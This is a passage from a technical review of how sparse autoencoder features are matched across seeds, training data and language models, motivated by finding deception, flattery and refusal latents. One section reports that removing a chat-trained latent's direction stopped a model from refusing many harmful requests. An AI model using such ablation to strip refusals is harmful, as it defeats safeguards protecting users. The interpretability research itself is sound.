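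If a latent splits into four equal parts, its similarity with each part is √0.25 = 0.5. Peng and colleagues use 0.7 as their default threshold for a match, for both cosines and correlations between activation values. At that threshold, a search would find no counterpart for the original latent, even though the four parts cover it completely. The sum of their activation values has a similarity of 1 with the original.

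If a latent splits unevenly, a one-to-one method can instead match one part and miss the rest. Parts that cover 64% and 36% of the original's activity have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to it, so the method matches only the first. A part needs at least 49% of the activity to reach 0.7, so a latent that splits into three or more equal parts always fails. Within one model, direction similarity would catch these splits, because in this idealized case every part keeps the original direction. That check isn't available when comparing two models.

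Absorption can give the same similarities as an uneven split. Suppose a specific latent absorbs 36% of a general latent's activity, and the two features rise and fall in proportion wherever they overlap. The intact general latent then has a similarity of 0.8 with its reduced counterpart and 0.6 with the absorbing latent. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at the specific latent in the first dictionary, which in the case of absorption has a similarity of 1 with the absorbing latent.

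Several concepts can also share a latent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", which might share a latent for "yellow" and each have further latents of their own. A strict one-to-one matching method can't represent this. The choice of method matters less when the dictionaries are very similar. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared one-to-one matching with taking each latent's nearest neighbour, using two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points. The two methods produced almost identical sets of matched latents. However, neither method gives a latent more than one partner, so their agreement isn't evidence that splits are rare.

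### Optimal transport between dictionaries

Optimal transport computes a many-to-many match between two whole dictionaries at once. In the version that Suvorikova and colleagues use, each latent has a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total activity. The method divides each latent's weight among the latents of the other dictionary, so that each of those receives a total equal to its own weight. Each unit of weight assigned from latent j to latent k adds a penalty of 2 × (1 − co-activation similarity), which is 0 for identical activation patterns and 2 for latents that are never active together. The method minimizes the total penalty plus a small extra term that spreads the assignments slightly and makes the solution unique.

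In the four-way split alone, 25% of the original latent's activity goes to each part. In the absorption example, 64% goes to the reduced general latent and 36% to the absorbing one, if the spreading term is close to zero. In a full dictionary, some of the activity can also go to other latents, so the percentages may differ from these. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories and found a latent in each that was active mostly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's activity went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other's total. The percentage match between two latents therefore depends on which latent's total it is measured against.

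The matching assigns all of each latent's activity to the other dictionary, even if that dictionary has nothing similar. High coverage is therefore informative only if the costs are also low, so Suvorikova and colleagues also define the fraction of activity assigned to partners above a minimum similarity. For the four-way split, this fraction is zero unless the minimum is 0.5 or lower. The total cost has the opposite bias, because it can be high even when no feature is missing. The four-way split costs 1 per unit of activity, which is half the maximum.

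A family of latents can also account for different shares of activity in the two dictionaries. If deception latents account for 2% of the activity in one model and 1% in the other, at least half of the first model's deception activity must be transported to latents outside the family, however well the two families correspond. The shares also depend on the text, since crime novels would activate deception latents more than recipes would. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that a large transported share doesn't by itself establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

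### A graded scale of recurrence

Claims that two models share a feature vary in strength. The scale below leaves out the features' directions, because comparing them requires a map between the models' activation spaces.

| Level | What the two models share | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared label | Latents whose descriptions name the same concept | Published labels or examples |
| Shared activation pattern | Latents, or groups of latents, that are active on the same passages | Activation values from both dictionaries on the same text |
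| Shared effect | Latents that change the output in the same way when researchers steer with them or remove them | Interventions on both models |
| Shared family structure | Groups of latents that divide the concept into similar parts and match mostly within the family, in both directions | Both full dictionaries and a shared text collection |

The levels are ordered from least to most demanding, but there can be evidence for one level without evidence for the level below it. When a company publishes a steering result for a closed dictionary and outsiders repeat it on an open model, we may know that the two features share a label and an effect but not whether their activation patterns agree.

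The similarity score for two latents must also exceed the chance level, which is the score that the same method gives to unrelated latents. Two unrelated latents that are each active on a random 1% of tokens, always at the same value, have a co-activation similarity of about 0.01. If each is active on a random half of tokens, the similarity is about 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of a shared activation pattern if both latents are rarely active, but no evidence if each is active on half of tokens.

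Shared family structure is the hardest level to reach because two families can match overall but be divided differently. One model might divide deception by subject, with latents for financial fraud and for infidelity, while another divides it by method, with latents for outright lies and for misleading omissions. The families' summed activations could agree closely, but no latent in one model would have a single counterpart in the other.

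## How far two dictionaries of one model agree

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model don't fully match, so the scale for a match score runs from chance level to their level of agreement rather than to 100%. Without knowing that level, we can't tell whether a low match rate between an open model and a proprietary one reflects differences between the models or variation between SAEs.

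### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Most of their tests used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens at one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model.

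Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 3,071 in another. To pair them, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

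By this test, the two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, while two dictionaries of Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. The pairs fell into two clusters, close counterparts and largely unrelated latents. In an earlier write-up of the study, the research group EleutherAI explained that the 0.7 cutoff excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two runs disagreed. That write-up gave 53% for a nearly identical Pythia setup, so the figure can apparently vary by about ten points between versions of the same experiment. Adding seeds increases the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

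Agreement fell as dictionaries got wider and as more latents were active per token, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found over 90% agreement between L1 dictionaries of GPT-2, although those were narrower. The closed models' dictionaries combine traits that should raise agreement with traits that should lower it. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries use an L1 penalty, which favours agreement, but the smallest is eight times as wide as the Llama ones. The GPT-4o dictionary uses a TopK rule and has 2.1 million latents, which should lower agreement, but Wang and colleagues trained it on 136 billion tokens, 17 times as many as were used for the Pythia SAEs. Outsiders can't measure agreement for either model, because they would have to train a second dictionary on it.

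### What the unshared latents are like

One Pythia latent was active on abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, well above the dictionary's average of 0.72. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a label about single characters inside longer, often non-English words. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret and still be missing when someone retrains the SAE. Latents that recurred across more seeds scored better on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

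*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures the stability of each latent across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A latent's stability score is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

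The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Their labels also tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for deception or flattery, which depend on meaning rather than spelling. But GPT-2 is a small, old model, and the study didn't examine safety-relevant concepts separately.

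Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3%) but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the standard TopK SAEs. The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents were stable, yet their labels could still get high detection scores, so retraining reveals a failure that label scores don't show.

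### Groups of latents are more stable than single ones

Two SAEs can find the same structure and divide it differently. Suppose a model uses every direction in a plane, and any two of them are enough to describe the activations there. One SAE might learn one pair of directions, and another SAE the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each latent's best match in the other dictionary would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. With a matching threshold just above that, no latents would count as shared, although both dictionaries cover the same plane.

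The GPT-2 study tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 itself, the main directions that summarized one dictionary's unstable latents also summarized the unstable latents of each other dictionary nearly as well as that dictionary's own main directions did.

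So groups are more stable than single latents, at least when the group is all the unstable latents together. But that group is very large, and its latents effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so agreement on the region they occupy is little evidence about any particular concept. The result is a reason to match feature families many-to-many, but it doesn't show that the family of deception latents recurs from one seed to the next. The researchers also caution that some unstable latents may have other causes.

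### Changing the amount of training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but shared only 2% of its latents with it by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. At 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. These SAEs used BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

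If the encoder and decoder pairings only have to agree on a partner, with no minimum similarity, the share of matched latents rises from 2% to 67%. These looser matches often mean little. In one low-similarity example, the latent from the dictionary trained on less data was active on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner was active on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

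Even the strict figures may overstate how well independently trained dictionaries agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of the archetypal SAE design to shared initialization. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which probably inflates match rates between neighbouring layers in that collection.

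Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grows if the training objective has a single best dictionary, training reaches it, and two more technical conditions hold. The differences between dictionaries trained with different random seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions often fails in practice.

### The 7-of-22 tally for Claude 3 Sonnet

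For the closed dictionaries, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* comes closest to measuring agreement, with a hand count. It took 22 safety-relevant latents that Anthropic had listed for the 1-million-latent dictionary, looked for related descriptions in the 34-million one, and found matches for 7. "Villainous plots to take over the world" matched "Expressions of desire to seize power", for instance, but latents for phishing, betrayal and spying on people had no match. It concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and that the seed might determine whether a dictionary contains a particular important feature.

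The count is too weak to support that conclusion. Anthropic published only a selection of the larger dictionary's latents, so "no match" means that no listed latent had a similar description. One commenter gave an 80% chance that at least some of the missing 15 would turn up in Anthropic's own browser for the dictionary, and the author accepted that the lists might be incomplete. This makes 7 of 22 too low, and feature splitting may also have hidden some matches. The count could also be too high, because one person judged the matches and some are loose. The latent for "Descriptions of criminal behavior of various kinds" counts as recurring because it was matched to one for violence, illegality, discrimination, sexual content and other offensive material. The 32% is close to the 30% for Llama only by coincidence, since one figure comes from comparing labels across widths and the other from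 comparing directions across seeds.

### Changing the kind of training text

An SAE can also miss a feature because its training text rarely contained it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes two SAEs for the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, both with 32,768 latents and the same settings. One was trained on the Pile, a general collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. The researchers tested how well each could rebuild the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

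A single latent from the chat-trained SAE approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 latents from the Pile-trained one. The chat-trained latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest Pile-trained latent was active on harmful content more generally, including words such as "bomb". Removing the chat-trained latent's direction from the model stopped it from refusing many of 100 harmful requests, and worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

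They trained only one SAE per text and model, so differences between seeds could account for part of the gap. But they also trained SAEs on the base model, and the one trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on Pile text. For this feature, the training text mattered more than the choice between base and chat model. A refusal latent that appears in one company's dictionary and not in another's may therefore reflect how much chat text each SAE was trained on.

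The training text can also affect stability. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compared five training texts for SAEs on GPT-2 small, with two seeds for each. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, *FaithfulSAE* found that dictionaries agree better across seeds when the model itself generated the training text.

### Applying a base model's dictionary to the chat model

The same team's earlier paper, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), applied an SAE for the base version of Mistral 7B to the chat version. On a scale where 0% means removing the activations, it preserved 98.9% of the chat model's ability to predict text, against 99.0% for an SAE trained on the chat model. Explained variance fell further, from 69% to 61%. These figures exclude the under 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, which the base SAE couldn't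 handle. Further training on 5 million tokens fixed this, compared with the 800 million needed to train a new SAE. The transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each latent behaves as it did in the base model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* measured the correlation between each latent's activations in a base model and in a fine-tuned version. The average correlation was 0.96 for a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics and 0.39 for a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on Python code, though roughly one in ten of the Gemma latents still exceeded 0.8. The test text came from the SAEs' original training data, so the figures don't measure how the latents behave on mathematics or code.

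Two dictionaries again differ more on refusal than their average scores suggest. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs with versions trained further on chat conversations. Both disturbed the chat model's predictions about equally, but the base SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat-trained SAEs. The GPT-4o dictionary also comes from a base model, so it may represent some aspects of the assistant's behaviour less accurately than a chat-trained one would.

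### Reading a match rate between two models

Suppose two dictionaries of one model share a fraction s of their latents, and dictionaries of two different models share a fraction c under the same matching rule. If c is close to s, the unmatched latents are no evidence that the models differ, because a second dictionary of the first model would have left about as many unmatched. If s is 30% and c is 28%, at most the two-point gap needs to be explained by differences between the models.

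The same reasoning applies to a single latent, with its reappearance rate p in place of s. A latent with p = 0.3 is missing from 70% of new dictionaries of its own model, so its absence from one dictionary of another model is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely if that model lacks the feature as if it has it. For a latent with p = 0.95, the limit is 20. Absence from several dictionaries of the other model is stronger evidence. If the feature exists there and reappears at the same rate, the chance that eight independent dictionaries all miss a latent with p = 0.3 is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

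The comparison only works if s and c come from the same kind of measurement. The published figures for agreement within one model vary enormously:

| Difference between the dictionaries | Model and SAE | Rule for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Llama 3 8B, TopK, 131K latents | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Seed | Pythia 160M, TopK, 32K latents | Same rule | 42% |
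| Seed | GPT-2, TopK, 16K latents | Any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| 5 million or 500 million training tokens | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 2% |
| 5 million or 500 million training tokens | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | Same partner, any cosine | 67% |
| Width, 1M or 34M latents | Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | One reader's judgment of published labels | 7 of 22 |

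Agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow, so an s measured at 32,000 latents is too high a standard for dictionaries with a million. When two dictionaries differ in width, the match rate also depends on which one's latent count is the denominator. A one-to-one match between Claude's smallest and largest dictionaries could cover every latent in the smaller one but only 3% of those in the larger.

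The matching rule is just as important. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines three agreement scores for a single pair of dictionaries: the average of each latent's best cosine similarity, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share. c and s must be computed with the same score. Two models also have different activation spaces, so many cross-model studies compare activation values instead of directions. The published seed figures are based on directions, so they can't serve as a baseline for these studies. Researchers would have to train two dictionaries on one model and compare those by activation values too. The two SAEs also need different starting weights, because a shared start would raise s and make the models look more different than they are.

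A c close to s doesn't establish that the models share any particular feature. Two models could match at the usual rate on grammar, place names and programming syntax while one had no counterpart for the other's deception latents, which are too few to affect the overall rate much. To interpret a missing deception latent, a researcher needs to know how often deception latents reappear when someone retrains the SAE on the same model.

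## Matching separately trained dictionaries of two open models

With two open models, a researcher can run the same text through both and record every latent's activations in both dictionaries. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) do this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They first pair latents that activate on the same tokens, then test whether the paired latents' decoder directions are arranged in the same way inside each model. The second stage compares only relations within each activation space, so it needs no map between the two spaces.

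### Pairing latents by their activation values

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the same web text through both models and record each latent's value on each token. Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for the Gemma models.
2. For each latent in one dictionary, compute the correlation between its values and those of every latent in the other dictionary, and keep the partner with the highest correlation.
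3. Discard pairs in which either latent's five strongest activations include a punctuation mark, a space, a line break or a special token. Also discard pairs whose five strongest tokens have no word in common, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
4. Discard many-to-one matches, so that each latent belongs to at most one pair.
5. Put the decoder directions of the surviving pairs into two matrices, with partners in the same row, and score how similar the two arrangements are.
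6. Shuffle the partners at random, score the arrangement again, and repeat, usually 100 times. The real pairing passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffled ones score as high.

The correlation is Pearson's, which subtracts each latent's average before comparing values. For rarely active latents it is close to co-activation similarity.

### Comparing arrangements with SVCCA and RSA

Two scores measure the arrangement in step 5. Suppose two made-up models have two-dimensional activations and four matched latents.

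| Latent | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| "mother" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "father" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| "Tuesday" | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| "Friday" | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Model B's directions are model A's turned by 90 degrees, so each latent has a cosine similarity of 0 with its own partner.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between every pair of latents in model A, does the same for model B, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Here the days are closest together in both models, the parents come next, and the remaining distances are also in the same order, so RSA is 1.

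Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the directions along which its latents vary most. It then finds the weighted sum of model A's coordinates and the weighted sum of model B's that correlate most strongly across the matched latents. It repeats this with further sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. In the table, A's first coordinate equals B's second, and A's second equals B's first with the sign reversed, so both correlations and the SVCCA score are 1.

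If we wrongly swap the matches for "father" and "Tuesday", RSA falls to −0.03. SVCCA falls only to 0.55, because with four latents in two dimensions it is easy to find sums that agree. Scores should therefore be compared with those from shuffled pairings. In Lan and colleagues' Pythia data, shuffled pairings averaged 0.05 for a group of 228 latents and 0.15 for a group of 24.

SVCCA also tolerates stretching. If model B's first coordinate were three times as large, SVCCA would still be 1, but RSA would be 0.77. This may be one reason RSA scores on real models are much lower than SVCCA scores.

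### Scores by model pair and layer

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It built one-to-one pairs greedily, taking the most correlated remaining pair at each step. The table shows its results beside those of Lan and colleagues.

| Models | Layers compared | Latents kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
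| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Son and colleagues) | 14 and 19 | – | 0.73 | Up to 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Lan and colleagues) | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 2 and 3 | 10% | 0.35 | – |
| Llama 3 8B chat and Llama 3.1 8B base | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | – |

Shuffled pairings of the Gemma 2 models had an SVCCA of about 0.01 to 0.03, so chance doesn't explain the real scores.

Middle layers match best. In Son and colleagues' grid of layers, SVCCA was 0.64 to 0.71 across the middle of both Gemma 2 models, about 0.35 in the early layers, and 0.37 on average for the last layer they used from the larger model. Layer 0 did not score above chance in any of Lan and colleagues' comparisons. The Llama pair uses a late layer out of 32, which may explain some of its low score. Its two dictionaries also differ in width and sparsity rule.

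Features that match closely in activation aren't necessarily arranged similarly in the two models. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. Son and colleagues' highest average correlation before filtering was 0.70, between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one. Both layers are near the end of their models, where the arrangements agree least.

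Lan and colleagues compared a normal Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights were random. Only about 1% of pairs survived and the scores were very low, so the similarity between trained models comes from what they learned and not just from the text. They also compared two SAEs of the same Pythia layer trained from different seeds, which gives a seed baseline for arrangement like the one for single latents. The average SVCCA was only 0.38, but this is probably too low a ceiling for the Pythia row of the table, because these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and the ones in that row on about 8 billion. The same comparison on a one-layer model of children's stories gave 0.94.

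### Latents about one topic

Lan and colleagues also scored the similarity of latents grouped by topic. They had GPT-4 list keywords for each topic, removed ambiguous ones by hand, and selected latents with a keyword among the five tokens that activated them most strongly. Between layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, SVCCA was 0.83 for the 24 pairs about emotions, 0.72 for the 32 about countries, and 0.59 for the 228 about time, all far higher than for shuffled pairings.

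The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 models gave lower scores for most topics. The 35 emotion pairs scored 0.60. The 21 country pairs scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

These groups are narrower than their names suggest. "Free" was the keyword that most often selected an "emotion" latent in Pythia, tied with "pain" in the smaller model. "Free" often has nothing to do with emotion. The groups are also defined by single words, and none concerns deception, flattery or insecure code. Lies rarely contain a word that marks them as lies, so a keyword search would miss many of the latents that matter most for the comparison with proprietary models.

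Lan and colleagues compared each topic's pairs with shuffled pairs and with randomly chosen latents, but not with equally well-correlated pairs drawn from all topics, a comparison they list as future work. Without it, we can't tell whether emotion latents match better than any other set of well-correlated latents would.

Son and colleagues got mixed results when they merged topics. The union of the "nature" and "people" latents had an SVCCA of 0.63, but the union of "country" and "people" had 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They speculate that models are unlikely to group countries with people during training, but the 0.63 and 0.03 come from different pairs of layers. They also tried phrases that join two topics, like "happy child". For emotions and time, the phrases matched better in early layers than either topic did alone, but they tested only this combination because of resource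 limits.

### What the filters remove

The filters typically leave about a fifth of the latents. In the Pythia layers with the emotion result, 8,170 of 32,768 latents pass the keyword filter, and 4,796 of those, or 15% of the total, also pass the one-to-one rule.

Some of the discarded latents may be good matches. Lan and colleagues point out that by the middle of a model, the activation at a punctuation mark can contain information about the words before it. A latent active on "!" in "I am BOB!" may represent names, while one active on "!" in "that cat ate!" may represent food. Correlation over a small sample can wrongly pair the two, so removing such latents raises the scores. But the filter also removes latents that represent the meaning of a whole sentence, and could discard one like the refusal latent in the chat-trained Qwen dictionary, which was active at the end of harmful requests.

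The one-to-one rule removes split latents, which matter for matching feature families. Lan and colleagues regard many-to-one matches as noise, and removing them raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 for the Pythia pair in the table. Son and colleagues found a much smaller effect, a rise in peak SVCCA from 0.69 to 0.73.

Rare latents are harder to match even before filtering. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about three times in 30,000 tokens, too few for a reliable correlation. Tripling the text to 90,000 tokens left the Pythia scores largely unchanged, but those scores cover only the latents that remained after filtering.

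The method also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, and each pair in the table comes from within one company's model family. Lan and colleagues tried pairing latents by meaning instead, which would remove this requirement, but the results were inconsistent. So there are no scores of this kind for models from different companies, such as Gemma and Llama, though these would be the most relevant to proprietary models.

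An SVCCA of 0.70 is therefore good evidence only that the latents that do match are related to each other in similar ways in both models. For example, if both models have latents for "mother", "father" and "Tuesday", the first two are probably close together in each. The score would be the same whether the other 80% of latents had no counterparts or all had counterparts that the filters removed. Lan and colleagues similarly conclude that SAEs capture some features that models share, but not consistently, and that unmatched regions don't show that the models differ there.

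### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

A different approach estimates a map between the two activation spaces and uses it to move a dictionary from one model to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They trained two maps, one in each direction:

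x_B ≈ x_A P↑ + b↑  and  x_A ≈ x_B P↓ + b↓

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activation vectors for the same token, written as rows. P↑ and P↓ are matrices, and b↑ and b↓ are fixed vectors. Training minimizes the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty when mapping up and then down, or down and then up, does not return the original vector.

To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the large model's activation down to the small model's space, applies the SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are linear apart from a fixed offset, these three steps are equivalent to one new SAE for the large model, which needs no further training. Latent i's decoder direction dᵢ becomes dᵢP↑, its encoder vector wᵢ becomes P↓wᵢ, and the offsets change to match.

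The transferred dictionaries work, but they explain much less variance than on their own models. The share fell from 79% on Gemma 2 2B to 58% on Gemma 2 9B, from 89% to 61% between two sizes of GPT-2, and from 83% to 48% between Pythia 70M and 160M. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the difference in dimension. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model has 3,584, so the transferred directions can't cover more than about two thirds of the larger space. Initializing a new SAE for Pythia 160M with the transferred dictionary saved 30–50% of the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance.

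They also moved steering vectors between the Gemma models. Each vector was the difference between average activations on English text and on text in another language. They measured how often the steered model answered in that language across 163 prompts.

| Language | 9B model steered with its own vector | 9B model steered with the 2B model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
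| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Common languages generally transferred better than rare ones. For French, the transferred vector worked far better than the native one, and Italian, Portuguese and Dutch showed the same pattern. The native vector is a poor baseline for these languages, so a ratio of transferred to native performance would overstate how well the map works.

Steering the chat versions of the same models towards an instructed format transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the map is the cause. They computed the steering vectors at the end of the prompt, after the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and the map's training data contained no such tokens. Latents for refusal or the assistant's persona may depend on the same tokens, so a map fitted only to web text could miss those latents.

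To find out which latents transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences five times, keeping the structure and changing the meaning. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. A latent for the last comma in a list would be structural. They then correlated each latent's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction before and after transfer. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or badly.

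Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings that have no direction in a smaller model. Deception and flattery latents would presumably be classified as semantic, so the average quality of a map is a poor predictor of whether they transfer. The classification is also noisy because it depends on how well the rewriting model performed.

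A latent can keep its role inside the model after transfer, as well as its meaning. One GPT-2 small latent reduces how much a later component attends to the start of the text, and it did the same after transfer to GPT-2 medium. But it also increased that attention in another component of GPT-2 medium, and Chen and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Models that differ by a rotation

A simpler map may be enough for two models that differ only in their random starting weights. McCann (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, compared nine such copies of Pythia 70M, along with copies of a toy model that matches brackets. When he applied one copy's SAE to another's activations, explained variance was negative in every layer from the second block onward, meaning the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average.

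He then found the rotation that brings one copy's activations closest to the other's on the same batch of text (the orthogonal Procrustes problem). Applying it raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. According to his accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), this is within 0.025 of what the SAE achieves on its own model at every internal position. The rotations look random, with an average distance from no rotation of 31.99, compared with an expected √(2 × 512) = 32 for a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions.

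The models are very small. The toy model has 104,000 parameters and Pythia 70M has 71 million, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3 8B. McCann states that he hasn't tested models with 10 billion parameters or more. He says that finding a pair of large open models for which rotation doesn't improve the transfer would refute the idea.

One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with the rest. About 98% of latents had a decoder direction in the other copy's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine for Pythia was over 0.9. He concludes that the decoders match and the encoders fail. But a random rotation moves decoder directions as much as encoder directions, and in 512 dimensions a randomly rotated direction is nearly perpendicular to the original. Something other than the models must have aligned the two sets of directions. The SAEs may have started from the same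 random weights and changed little during training, which would produce this pattern, but that is conjecture. He also lists Lan and colleagues among the studies that rely on decoder cosines between models, but they paired latents by activation and chose scores that a rotation doesn't affect.

The recovered explained variance is also weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In a calibration test on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, McCann found explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that aligned only the overall distributions of the two models' activations could therefore restore a high score even if individual latents did not keep their meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar gap on artificial data with known features, where three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered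 only 7–9% of the features. To show that a deception latent kept its meaning after the rotation, a researcher would have to check the passages on which it activates in the second model.

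## Training one dictionary on several models

When two separately trained dictionaries fail to match, the cause can as easily be the SAEs as the models. Training one dictionary on both models avoids this problem because the models share each latent from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call such a dictionary a crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They note that clustering the latents of separate SAEs could in theory give the same result, but that the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult.

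### One activation value, two decoder directions

For each token, a crosscoder computes a single set of activation values from both models' activation vectors, then uses a separate decoder to rebuild each vector. For models A and B,

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᴬ · xᴬ + wᵢᴮ · xᴮ + cᵢ)

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ  and  x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the two models' vectors for the same piece of text. Each latent has one activation value and a decoder direction for each model, so there is no need to estimate a map between the two models' spaces, even when the spaces have different dimensions.

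The lengths of a latent's two directions show how much it contributes to each model. Researchers summarize them as the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

Suppose a made-up crosscoder joins a model with two-entry vectors to one with three-entry vectors.

| Latent | Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
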